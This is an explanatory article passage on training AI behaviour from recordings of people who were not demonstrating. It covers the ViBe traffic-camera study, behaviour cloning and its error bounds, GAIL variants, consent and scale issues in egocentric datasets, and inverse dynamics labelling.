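# Learning behaviour from recordings of people who were not demonstrating

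## What is missing when nobody meant to demonstrate

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program acquires a behaviour from recorded examples of someone carrying it out, rather than from hand-written rules. Most of the examples have come from people who knew they were teaching, such as laboratory subjects in motion-capture suits or operators steering a robot arm by remote control. By contrast, a traffic camera over a roundabout in the Dutch city of Purmerend recorded about 10,000 car journeys by drivers who were not trying to demonstrate anything. The footage shows where each car went, but not its steering angle, its pedal positions or its destination beyond the edge of the frame, and nothing in it marks which crossings were skilful and which were careless.

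In *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild*, Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) used this footage to train simulated road users with a system called ViBe ("video to behaviour"). Developers of self-driving cars do much of their testing in simulation, where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians have to behave like real ones. Hand-written models of road users are laborious to write and miss much of the variety in how people move. The camera was already running, whereas recruiting drivers or fitting their cars with sensors would have been expensive and produced little data.

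The subject takes its name from the title of the paper by Behbahani and colleagues, who define demonstrations "in the wild" as records of behaviour "that was occurring anyway", captured by sensors installed for another purpose. Much of the data now given this label meets only one of those two conditions.

### The behaviour-cloning objective

An observation $o_t$ is whatever a system receives at time $t$, such as a camera image. An action $a_t$ is the command it issues in response, such as a steering angle, a key press or a joint movement. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given an observation, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the neural network that computes those probabilities. A demonstration is a record of someone's behaviour that a system uses as an example to learn from. In the convenient case, it is a sequence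 of pairs $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$, each containing an observation and the action the demonstrator took.

Given such pairs, the simplest method is behaviour cloning. Training adjusts the policy until it gives the highest probability it can to the actions that the demonstrators really took. For a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations $\tau$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

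This is ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the recorded action as the target. If the policy predicts a steering angle with a bell-shaped error of fixed width, maximising the sum amounts to minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded angles. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the same procedure for a robot arm. The model predicts the next joint angles from the robot's state and camera images at one moment, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and what the arm did.

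Policies for present-day robots take in more than one image. The version that Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, give in their survey of the field is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l).$$

Here the policy takes in the images so far, the history $s_{\le t}$ of the robot's own body (joint positions and whether the gripper is open), and a written instruction $l$, such as "put the cup on the shelf". From these it predicts a short run of future actions, $a_{t:t+H}$. Predicting a run of actions keeps the robot's movements consistent from one moment to the next.

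Traffic-camera footage leaves most of this formula blank. Without $a$ there is no recorded answer whose probability training could raise, and the objective cannot be computed at all. Suppose that somebody recovers the steering angles by other means. The instruction $l$ is still absent, and its absence does damage of its own. If $g$ stands for the driver's destination, a policy that learns without it converges on

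$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid o)\, \pi(a \mid o, g),$$

a blend of what drivers bound for different places would do, weighted by how common each destination is. At a fork where half the traffic goes left and half goes right, a policy of this kind turns left half the time, whatever its passenger wants. A policy that outputs a single angle under the squared-error rule does worse, because the average of left and right points at the kerb.

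Both formulas also lack a term for quality, so every recorded action counts as a correct answer with the same weight, including the actions of a driver who was looking at a phone.

### Early work without recorded actions

Imitation from observation means learning from what a demonstrator's behaviour looked like, with no record of the commands behind it. Two projects from 2018 showed that this could be done with YouTube videos. Aytar and colleagues trained a program to play Atari games with the help of videos of people playing them. Peng and colleagues took clips of people performing acrobatics, used an off-the-shelf vision program to estimate the body's three-dimensional pose, and rewarded a simulated character for matching those poses in sequence. Both learners could practise in a game or simulator, trying actions until the result resembled the video, so they did not need to know which commands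 the original performer had used.

That approach suits a performer who is alone. Behbahani and colleagues point out that the Atari program controlled one player in a flat world and the acrobats had nobody to avoid. But a car at a roundabout has no fixed series of positions worth copying, because the right place to be depends on what the other cars do. They also mention earlier studies of naturally occurring behaviour, including models of basketball teams and taxi drivers. Those studies relied on sensors or hand labelling for exact information about what people had done. ViBe's only inputs were raw video and satellite images of the junction.

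### Who filmed, and who agreed

Most of the material now comes from four kinds of recording, which differ in what they omit and in what the people recorded agreed to.

| Source | Who films | Did the person know and agree? | Actions recorded? | Goal recorded? | Quality recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | The organisation training the robot | Yes, operating the robot is the job | Yes, as robot commands | Usually, as a written instruction | Partly, if staff discard bad runs |
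| Paid head-camera recording | The wearer, for a company that sells or uses the footage | The wearer, yes; co-workers and passers-by, not necessarily | Sometimes hand and head positions, no robot commands | Sometimes, as an assigned task or a later label | Seldom |
| Online video | Whoever posts it, for viewers | Often to being filmed, which is not agreement to train a machine | Rarely | Sometimes, in a title or narration | Rarely |
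| Fixed public camera | A city or road authority | May notice the camera; has no practical chance to refuse | No | No | No |

Remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, fills in the formula almost completely, and the recorded actions already fit the robot because the robot performed them. But each hour of recording takes a robot and a person to operate it, and as Potter notes, operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. He believes only a fraction of what they record is useful for training.

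Online video is the reverse case, plentiful but with almost no accompanying data. Feng and colleagues point out that human videos are not action data for robots, since they lack both commands that a robot could execute and any reading of the body's internal state. Online video also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a demonstration in the wild. The cook in an instructional clip is demonstrating on purpose, though only to human viewers, and has probably cut the failed attempts. Footage from a public camera has no such editing, but its subjects have had the least say of any group in the table.

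Paid head-camera recording has grown fastest, and its use of the phrase "in the wild" is the furthest from the phrase's 2018 meaning. Engineers call such footage egocentric video because the person acting wears the camera. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a platform from the San Francisco startup Memories.ai on which contributors accept paid recording tasks and wear a camera of under 45 grams on the head, chest or wrist. The robot maker Figure similarly pays people to film everyday tasks. Customers ask for particular work environments, tasks and camera angles, including wrist views that show exactly when a hand touches an object. Somebody paid to record themselves making coffee may well make it as they always do, but they are wearing the camera to teach a machine, and in some cases they are making the coffee for that purpose too.

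Dataset publishers use the label "in the wild" loosely. Human Archive's *Ego500* offers 500 hours of "in-the-wild" first-person video of real work, with more than 310,000 action annotations. *Egocentric-100K*, which shows people doing manual labour, comes with a comparison to "previous in-the-wild egocentric datasets". Humaid Tech presents *EgoViz-120* (2026) as real-world data, but its camera wearers are trained operators who consented to both the recording and its public release. Feng and colleagues also contrast "in the wild" with "scripted", a distinction that concerns the behaviour and leaves out who put the camera there.

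The looser usage has a reasonable defence. A warehouse worker who wears a camera through a normal shift moves much more as people do in everyday work than a laboratory subject does, and that may be all a robot engineer cares about. The worker has also agreed to be recorded, which the drivers of Purmerend were never asked to do. But the usage hides selection. The buyer helps choose the tasks, and people who know what the footage is for may slow down or keep their hands in view. A policy trained on such recordings learns how people work when someone is paying to watch them, and how much that differs from unwatched work has to be measured.

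Consent also covers only the person who gave it. Shao notes that wearable cameras can pick up co-workers and passers-by. Humaid Tech deals with this by automatically blurring faces in all its footage, including those of the operators and anyone in the background. Blurring hides people's faces but doesn't obtain their consent.

### How much footage there is

The Purmerend recording lasted 850 minutes, a little over 14 hours. Most of the robot-learning projects in Feng and colleagues' table that report hours of human video used between a few dozen and a few thousand hours, and the largest used 13,000 hours from YouTube. *EgoScale* (February 2026), a project on dexterous robot hands, used 20,854 hours of egocentric video with action labels, which its developers say is more than twenty times as much as earlier efforts.

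In the autumn, the chip maker NVIDIA released Human-1M, a dataset named for a million hours. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company has published a tenth of a one-million-hour internal collection, which pairs head-camera video with continuous head and hand tracking and verbal descriptions. NVIDIA's own announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), confirms the 100,000 open hours and says they were used to train GR00T 2, the robot model introduced on 9 November. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that the full training mix contained about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people working with a handheld gripper, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Human video made up over nine-tenths of the total, and only the teleoperated hours included a robot's own commands.

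Other collections are similar in scale to NVIDIA's public release. *Egocentric-100K* holds 100,405 hours in about two million clips, with an average of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,000 people. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, introduced that company's dataset in September as a release of 100,000 hours. However, the dataset card lists only "planned" durations for the main component, 80,000 hours with hand positions and another 10,000 that add the full body. The 100,000-hour figure is therefore best read as a target until the files confirm it.

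Commercial figures are higher still, and they count different things. Memories.ai told Shao that its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing, and that it wants ten million by March 2027. In Korea, 조 (2026) reported in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that one American customer of the video-analysis company Twelve Labs, a supplier of robot training data, was asking for at least 7.3 million hours of analysis a year, or 20,000 hours a day. That figure measures demand for processing and gives little indication of how much distinct footage exists, or how much of it anybody will train on.

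Hours of footage are a crude measure of how much a robot can learn. Mopping floors accounts for 47% of the footage in Humaid Tech's collection, and a model generated the labels without human checking. A robot will learn much less from the next thousand hours of mopping than it did from the first ten, and more hours won't add kinds of information that the camera never captured.

### What has to be recovered or assumed

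Recordings can omit some of the physical facts a learner needs to work out what happened. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass, its friction and even whether something is touching it. An image of a hand closed around a cup, for example, may not show whether the grip is firm.

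A recording may also not show which actions caused what happened. A car may slow down because the driver braked, because the driver eased off the accelerator, or because the road went uphill. When a robot learns from a person, recovering the person's actions is still not enough. Human and robot wrists can do different things, so somebody must also work out which robot command corresponds to which human movement.

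It is hard to tell from a recording what the person wanted. For example, a car may leave the frame before it reaches its destination. We also need to know the person's goal to judge how well they acted. Circling a roundabout twice is poor driving for a commuter but sensible for someone looking for the right exit. Anyone who trains a system to treat every recorded action as correct is assuming, without checking, that the people recorded were competently pursuing the same goal the system will be given.

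The person acted on what they knew, which the camera may not have recorded. A driver brakes at an empty crossing because she has heard a siren, or because a child ran out there last week. The footage has no sound and began this morning, so it contains neither reason. A policy trained on it gets examples of drivers both stopping and not stopping at the same empty crossing, with nothing to explain the difference.

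## From traffic-camera footage to simulated drivers

To learn to drive from the Purmerend footage, a policy needs a record of where each road user was at each moment. ViBe extracts this record from the roundabout video using mostly standard computer-vision components. Its developers had to decide which paths to trust and what to count as an action, and those decisions determine much of what the simulated drivers can learn.

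### From pixels to positions on the ground

The 850 minutes of video, at 15 frames per second, came to 765,000 frames. Behbahani and colleagues ran the video through Mask R-CNN, an object detector that draws a rectangle around each object it finds and assigns it to a class. They used a ready-made version, trained on a public collection of labelled photographs, and kept only its detections of cars, buses, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles.

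A rectangle in an image gives a position in pixels, whereas a driving model needs metres. The wide-angle view of a traffic camera also distorts the scene. Engineers usually calibrate a camera by photographing a checkerboard of known size, but the researchers had no access to this one. Instead they took a satellite image of the roundabout from Google Maps, marked the same landmarks in both pictures, corrected the distortion and solved for the camera matrix. This is a grid of 12 numbers, $P$, that relates a point $(X, Y, Z)$ in the scene to the pixel $(u, v)$ where it appears:

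$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = P \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale factor that depends on how far away the point is.

The equation maps points in the scene to pixels in the image, but ViBe has to map pixels back to points in the scene. Each pixel corresponds to a line of points extending away from the lens, so ViBe assumes a fixed height $Z$ for each class of object, which leaves a single point on the line. The assumption introduces some error. If ViBe gives a tall van the height of an ordinary car, it places the van too far from the camera, and the error grows where the camera views the road at a shallow angle.

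### Joining positions into paths

The detector treats each frame separately, so it doesn't connect a car in one frame with the same car in the next. The simplest way to connect them is to link the rectangles that overlap most, measured by dividing the area two rectangles share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IOU). At 15 frames per second, a car's rectangle usually overlaps with its previous one, but the link breaks when the detector misses the car for a few frames or a bus hides it.

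ViBe also uses appearance and motion. For appearance, the researchers first ran an overlap tracker over the whole video to get short fragments of track. Two pictures from one fragment should show the same road user, and two from fragments far apart in time almost certainly show different ones. The researchers used these pairs, without labelling any by hand, to train a Siamese network, which converts each picture into a list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to pictures of the same road user.

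For motion, ViBe uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving object through noisy measurements. The filter predicts a position on the ground, $\bar p_t$, from the object's recent movement and then corrects it with the measured position $z_t$. In simplified form,

$$\hat p_t = \bar p_t + K_t\,(z_t - \bar p_t),$$

where the weight $K_t$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and close to 0 when the measurement is noisy.

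A new detection can join a track only if it falls within a fixed radius of the filter's prediction and looks similar enough to the track's earlier pictures. When several detections could join several tracks, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total difference in appearance. ViBe then tries to match the remaining detections to tracks by overlap. Any detection still unmatched starts a new track, and a track ends after too many frames without a match.

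To test the tracker, Behbahani and colleagues labelled 43 paths by hand. They compared ViBe with a plain overlap tracker and with Deep SORT, a leading tracker at the time.

| Tracker | Tracks produced for 43 real paths | Identity precision | Identity recall | Identity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOU | 400 | 50.3% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Deep SORT | 129 | 66.6% | 69.7% | 68.1% |
| ViBe | 97 | 68.1% | 73.1% | 70.5% |

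Identity precision is the share of the tracker's detections that it attached to the right road user. Identity recall is the share of the hand-labelled detections that the tracker recovered with the right identity, and F1 combines the two. ViBe beats plain overlap by a wide margin, but it leads Deep SORT by only 2.4 points of F1, on 43 paths from one scene. The researchers had given Deep SORT their own appearance network, so they attribute the difference mainly to ViBe running the Kalman filter in ground coordinates instead of image coordinates.

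According to Behbahani and colleagues, the 54 surplus tracks arise because the tracker loses a road user partway and picks it up again as a new one, not because it detects cars that weren't there. On average, it splits each path into more than two pieces. The roughly 10,000 car trajectories therefore probably represent fewer separate journeys, about 4,400 if the ratio from the test held throughout.

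### The discarded crashes

Before training, the researchers removed every track that involved a collision or a very high speed because they considered these to be tracking errors. Most of them probably were. A tracker that confuses two cars produces a path that jumps across the road, and a car with the wrong assumed height can appear to overlap the car next to it. Real crashes are rare enough that 14 hours of footage from one roundabout may not contain any.

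But the rule doesn't distinguish tracking errors from real crashes, so it would delete both. It may also have removed some near misses. When position estimates are off by half a metre, two cars that passed within half a metre of each other can seem to touch. The training data would then include less of the tight and risky driving that happened on the road.

This matters for testing self-driving cars, since dangerous encounters are among the most useful things to simulate. A later model, NeuralNDE, takes the opposite approach. According to *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026), it models safety-critical events as well as ordinary driving and adjusts how often they occur to match real-world statistics. Those statistics have to come from far more data than one camera can gather in 14 hours.

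### What counts as an action

The researchers rebuilt the roundabout in Unity, a game engine, using Google Maps as a guide to the roads, pavements and crossings. Their simulator can start at any frame of the recording and replay the tracks from there while a policy controls one or more of the cars.

The policy receives simulated laser-scanner readings, which give the distance to nearby roads, crossings and road users, and how fast those road users are moving. It also receives the car's heading, its distance from its goal and the exit it should take. It outputs a displacement, which is how far the car moves in each direction on the ground before the next step.

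This choice of output disposes of the missing steering angles. If $p_t$ is the tracked position at time $t$, the demonstrator's action is simply

$$a_t = p_{t+1} - p_t,$$

and every track supplies it. Such an action says nothing about the pedals or the steering wheel, so the learned policy could not operate a real car without another controller. It is also sensitive to tracking noise. A car at 30 km/h covers about 56 centimetres between frames, so an error of 20 centimetres in one position changes the recorded action by more than a third.

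Zhang and Ohn-Bar (2021) made a similar choice in *Learning by Watching*, whose system learns from the cars around a moving, sensor-equipped vehicle. They tried to infer the other drivers' steering, throttle and brake commands, but found the problem ill-posed because the visible motion did not determine the commands. They instead used waypoints, the successive positions a car passes through, and left a conventional controller to work out the commands. Their policy completed 92% of routes on a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator with 30 minutes of driving data, and 82% with 10 minutes. A watched driver may brake for something the recording vehicle cannot see, which is a bigger problem for a moving viewpoint than for a high fixed camera. Zhang and Ohn-Bar therefore gave the policy a map of the hidden areas, and also corrected any waypoints that the visible scene could not explain.

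The footage does not record where drivers were heading, so ViBe gives each simulated driver the last state of its recorded track as its goal. This works well when the track covers a complete crossing of the roundabout, since the last state shows which exit the driver took. If the tracker lost the car partway through, the goal may be a spot in the middle of the road.

### Why small errors grow

Observations, displacements and goals are enough to train a policy by behaviour cloning, but the policy learns only from situations that human drivers got into. Once it is driving, its own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it takes a bend slightly too wide and ends up nearer the kerb than any recorded driver, it has no examples of what to do there. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again, a problem researchers call compounding error.

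A policy that errs on 0.1% of steps has about a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of making no errors over 300 steps, which is 20 seconds at 15 frames per second. Roughly one drive in four therefore contains an error, and the damage depends on whether the policy can recover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage for the case where it may not recover:

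$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same quantity for the human demonstrator. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encountered. The bound on the added cost grows with the square of the drive's length, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

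*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition behind the square. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy never recovers, it loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. In the example above, multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over $t$ gives an expected loss of about 41 steps out of 300, within the bound of 90. If the policy recovered immediately from every error, the expected loss would be 0.3 steps.

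Much therefore depends on whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, which it can learn to do if somebody shows it how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss, the learner's added loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. However, DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training, and the drivers filmed in Purmerend were not available to do so.

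For some time researchers took the squared growth to be the normal price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid it when training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. Their basic result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now measures reward instead of cost. $R$ is the largest total reward a drive can earn, $n$ the number of recorded drives and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training chooses among. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The length of the drive does not appear in it. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with the length, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$.

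The proof is based on whole drives rather than single steps. The policy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so the shift from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's own adds no error.

The result holds only if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the policies considered include the demonstrator's own, and the same learned parameters are used at every time step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had proved that squared growth is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can question the expert, but the proof allows a separate rule at every step. Modern policies use one network throughout, so the third condition is usually easy to meet.

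The other two conditions are harder to satisfy with recordings of strangers. Drivers who see the same gap in traffic will not all pull out. Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators vary like this, the number of recorded drives needed grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length of the drive. The drivers also responded to things that ViBe's simulated scanner does not register, such as a pedestrian's glance, so there may be no policy based on the scanner's readings that reproduces what they did. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors again grow with length when the available policies cannot represent the demonstrator. Adjusting the step-by-step training objective limits this growth but cannot remove it.

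Displacements are also difficult to imitate because they vary continuously, and a policy almost never reproduces a continuous quantity exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system being controlled damps out disturbances by itself. Their result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or that add a fixed amount of noise to a deterministic action. In their experiments, policies that committed to several actions at a time did better. They also proved that behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, but the second is not available for traffic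 footage because passing motorists cannot be asked to explore.

These theorems describe worst cases and do not predict what will happen at a particular roundabout. In a simulated walking task with continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. Researchers therefore have to measure how badly behaviour cloning drifts in traffic.

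### Learning from a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) offers a way to practise without an expert to consult. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train two neural networks against each other. One is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. The other is a discriminator, $D_\phi$, which takes an observation and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the policy and not from a human. In the version that ViBe uses, the objective is

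$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log D_\phi(o,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D_\phi(o,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ stands for the recorded drivers. Training alternates between the two networks. An update to $\phi$ makes the discriminator better at telling the two sources apart, and an update to $\theta$ makes the policy's behaviour harder to distinguish from the recordings.

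The policy learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. Its reward for each step is $-\log D_\phi(o,a)$. If the discriminator gives a 99% probability that an action came from the policy, the reward is about 0.01, and if it gives 10%, the reward is about 2.3. The policy gets a reward even in situations that no recorded driver was in, so if drifting towards the kerb leads to a series of low rewards, it can learn to steer back.

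With a perfect discriminator, GAIL minimises the difference between how often the policy takes each action in each situation and how often the demonstrators do. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on a simple reaching task.

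GAIL's drawback is the amount of simulated practice it needs. Ho and Ermon found that it took about as many simulated steps as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. In traffic, an untrained policy also soon leaves the road, where the discriminator can easily identify its behaviour as artificial. Nearly every action then earns almost no reward, so these early steps give the policy little information about which actions were better.

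### Horizon GAIL

Behbahani and colleagues' remedy is to keep the policy close to recorded situations at first and release it gradually. They call the method Horizon GAIL. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps that the policy drives before the simulator stops, and it starts at 1. Training then goes through the following cycle:

1. The simulator picks a random moment from a recorded track and puts every road user at the position, speed and heading they had at that moment.
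2. The policy takes over one car and drives it for $H$ steps.
3. The discriminator trains on a sample of the policy's actions and a sample of recorded ones.
4. Each of the policy's actions earns its reward from the updated discriminator.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy.
6. After every 100 rounds of training, $H$ goes up by one.

A policy that drives for only one or two steps could learn to be short-sighted, for example by accelerating towards a queue it will never reach. To prevent this, a third network, the critic $V_\psi$, estimates how much reward would have followed if the drive had gone on. The total that the policy learns to increase is

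$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^H V_\psi(o_{t+H}),$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

At $H=1$ the method resembles behaviour cloning, because the policy always starts from a situation a person was in. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the simulator carries out the policy's action and the critic assesses where it led. With no limit on $H$, the method is identical to GAIL.

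Training lasted 5,000 rounds of 1,024 steps each. On the schedule above, $H$ reaches about 50 by the end, or a little over three seconds if a simulated step lasts as long as a video frame. The policy would then have learned about longer stretches of driving only through the critic's estimates. Adding a step to $H$ every 50 rounds or every 200 gave much the same performance.

### How well the simulated drivers did

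Behbahani and colleagues compared Horizon GAIL with behaviour cloning, standard GAIL and PS-GAIL, a version for many cars at once. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) had introduced PS-GAIL in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*. Standard GAIL trains a policy to drive one car among replayed human drivers. When copies of that policy drive all the cars, each encounters behaviour that was absent from its training, and a small mistake by one can disrupt the cars around it. To address this, PS-GAIL trains one shared policy to drive several cars at once and raises their number in stages, up to 100. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used recordings of two American highways, where movement varies less than at a roundabout with pedestrians and cyclists.

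In the test, each policy drove all the cars in four separate stretches of held-out recording, each 4,000 steps long, or about four and a half minutes at the video's frame rate. Pedestrians and other road users followed their recorded paths. The researchers then compared the simulated traffic with the real traffic in five ways. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the cars' speeds, the places they occupied, and velocity and place together. They also counted collisions and failures to reach the correct exit.

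Horizon GAIL outperformed the other methods, colliding least often and producing paths most like the recorded ones. Its training was also steadier over three runs, whereas standard GAIL and PS-GAIL fluctuated so much that their results depended heavily on when training stopped. To allow for this, the comparison used each method's best round.

Behaviour cloning did well on these measures compared with standard GAIL and PS-GAIL, which Behbahani and colleagues attribute to the large amount of data. But the individual paths it produced soon became implausible as small errors built up. Overall distributions can hide this kind of failure, because a set of cars may have the right mix of speeds and positions even if some drive over the central island.

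The evidence shows that ordinary traffic footage can train a usable driving model, and that the gradual horizon helped in this setting. It comes from a single roundabout in Purmerend, so it cannot show whether the policy could drive elsewhere. The test also gave each simulated driver the exit that the real driver had taken, so it measured how the policies drove, not whether they could predict where people wanted to go. Everything took place in simulation, where pedestrians kept to their recorded paths and could not step back from an approaching car. A collision might therefore be the policy's fault, or the replayed pedestrian might have walked into a car that had not been there in real life.

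### Road-user models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent models of road users have replaced the discriminator with a technique from language models. SMART, which several newer systems build on, divides movement into a fixed vocabulary of short motions, or tokens. It predicts each road user's next token from the map and everyone's recent movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) report in *RLFTSim* that SMART was trained on more than a billion motion tokens. This is behaviour cloning on a far larger scale than ViBe's, with a fixed set of actions instead of continuous displacements.

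Compounding error remains a problem. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) still identifies the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead to as a weakness of these systems. Developers now usually address it with a second phase of training, in which the model acts on its own predictions.

*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) introduced CAT-K, a widely used method for this phase. At each step, the program chooses whichever of the model's most probable next motions ends closest to the recorded path, and continues from there. The model therefore trains on situations that differ slightly from the recording and learns to return to the recorded path. Like Horizon GAIL, CAT-K keeps the model near the data while letting its actions affect the situations it faces next, but it needs neither a discriminator nor a reward.

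Ahmadi and colleagues point out a drawback of staying near the recording. Once a simulated car is in a dangerous position, abruptly returning to the recorded path may not be the most realistic next move. They fine-tune a trained SMART model with reinforcement learning. Their system generates a group of possible continuations of a scene and uses the realism measure from a public benchmark for simulated road users to score how well the group's speeds, distances between cars and positions on the road match the recording. Each continuation's reward depends on how much the group's score would fall without it. The method improved realism on Waymo's public driving data. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines the two approaches, applying CAT-K first and then reinforcement learning.

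Most simulators now learn from the logs of sensor-equipped cars instead of footage from fixed cameras. A moving car records many more places than a fixed camera, but only from street level and only in part. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) warns that this partial view can teach a model false connections between a situation and an action. For instance, if a driver stops for a pedestrian hidden from the sensors, the model may link the stop to something else in view.

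Road-safety researchers still use fixed cameras. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes extracting paths and near-collisions from video as now relatively straightforward. The paper is about using learned driver models in traffic simulations to estimate how often crashes will happen. A model trained only on collision-free tracks would be a poor choice for this purpose.

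A model can imitate only behaviour that appears in its recordings, however they were collected. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Waymo's widely used motion dataset contains very few cyclists and patchy information about traffic signals. It instead uses self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by practising with one another, without human demonstrations. Developers can include as many cyclists as they want in self-play, but the results are not evidence of how people in Purmerend ride.

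## Inferring unrecorded actions from a small labelled sample

ViBe could use a car's change of position as its action because the tracks already contained it. Screen recordings contain no such substitute. A program that operates a computer has to output key presses and mouse movements, and people who post videos of their games or spreadsheets seldom post a log of their inputs. Researchers therefore pay a few people to play or work while software logs their inputs, and use that small sample to infer the inputs in everyone else's videos.

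The method has three stages. Developers first use the small sample to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from what was visible before and after it. They then run this model over a much larger collection of video, so that every frame acquires an inferred action label. Finally, they train a policy on that collection by behaviour cloning, as if the labels were records of what people did. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, keep the usual behaviour-cloning objective but draw each action from the inverse dynamics model:

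$$a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ receives the frames up to time $t$, whereas the inverse dynamics model $p_{\text{IDM}}$ receives the whole clip, including everything after $t$.

### Why labelling is easier than acting

Suppose someone editing a document selects a sentence and presses Cmd+C. The screen doesn't change, so nobody watching could tell that they had copied anything until the sentence appears in another paragraph a few seconds later. A labelling model can use the paste as evidence for the copy, but a policy has to copy before there is anything to paste, which requires some idea of what the person is trying to do.

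*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained a labelling model on computer games and varied how far past each action it could see. With no look-ahead, the model labelled 38.6% of keyboard actions correctly. Accuracy rose to 49.2% with 50 milliseconds of look-ahead and to 73.0% with 100 milliseconds, but improved little beyond that. For sideways mouse movements, the correlation between inferred and true values rose from 0.11 to 0.80 with the first 50 milliseconds. A labeller with no look-ahead is in the same position as a policy, so these figures give a rough idea of how much harder it is to predict a player's next action than to recognise it afterwards.

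Bayes' rule shows what the labeller relies on. For two successive frames,

$$p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}) \;\propto\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)\; p_{\text{lab}}(a_t \mid o_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of the observed change if the person took action $a_t$. The second is how often people in the labelled sample took that action in that situation. If only one key could have produced the change, the first factor determines the answer, whether or not the person in the video behaves like the people in the sample. If several keys could have produced it, the labeller has to rely on what people in the sample usually did.

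### From random exploration to Minecraft

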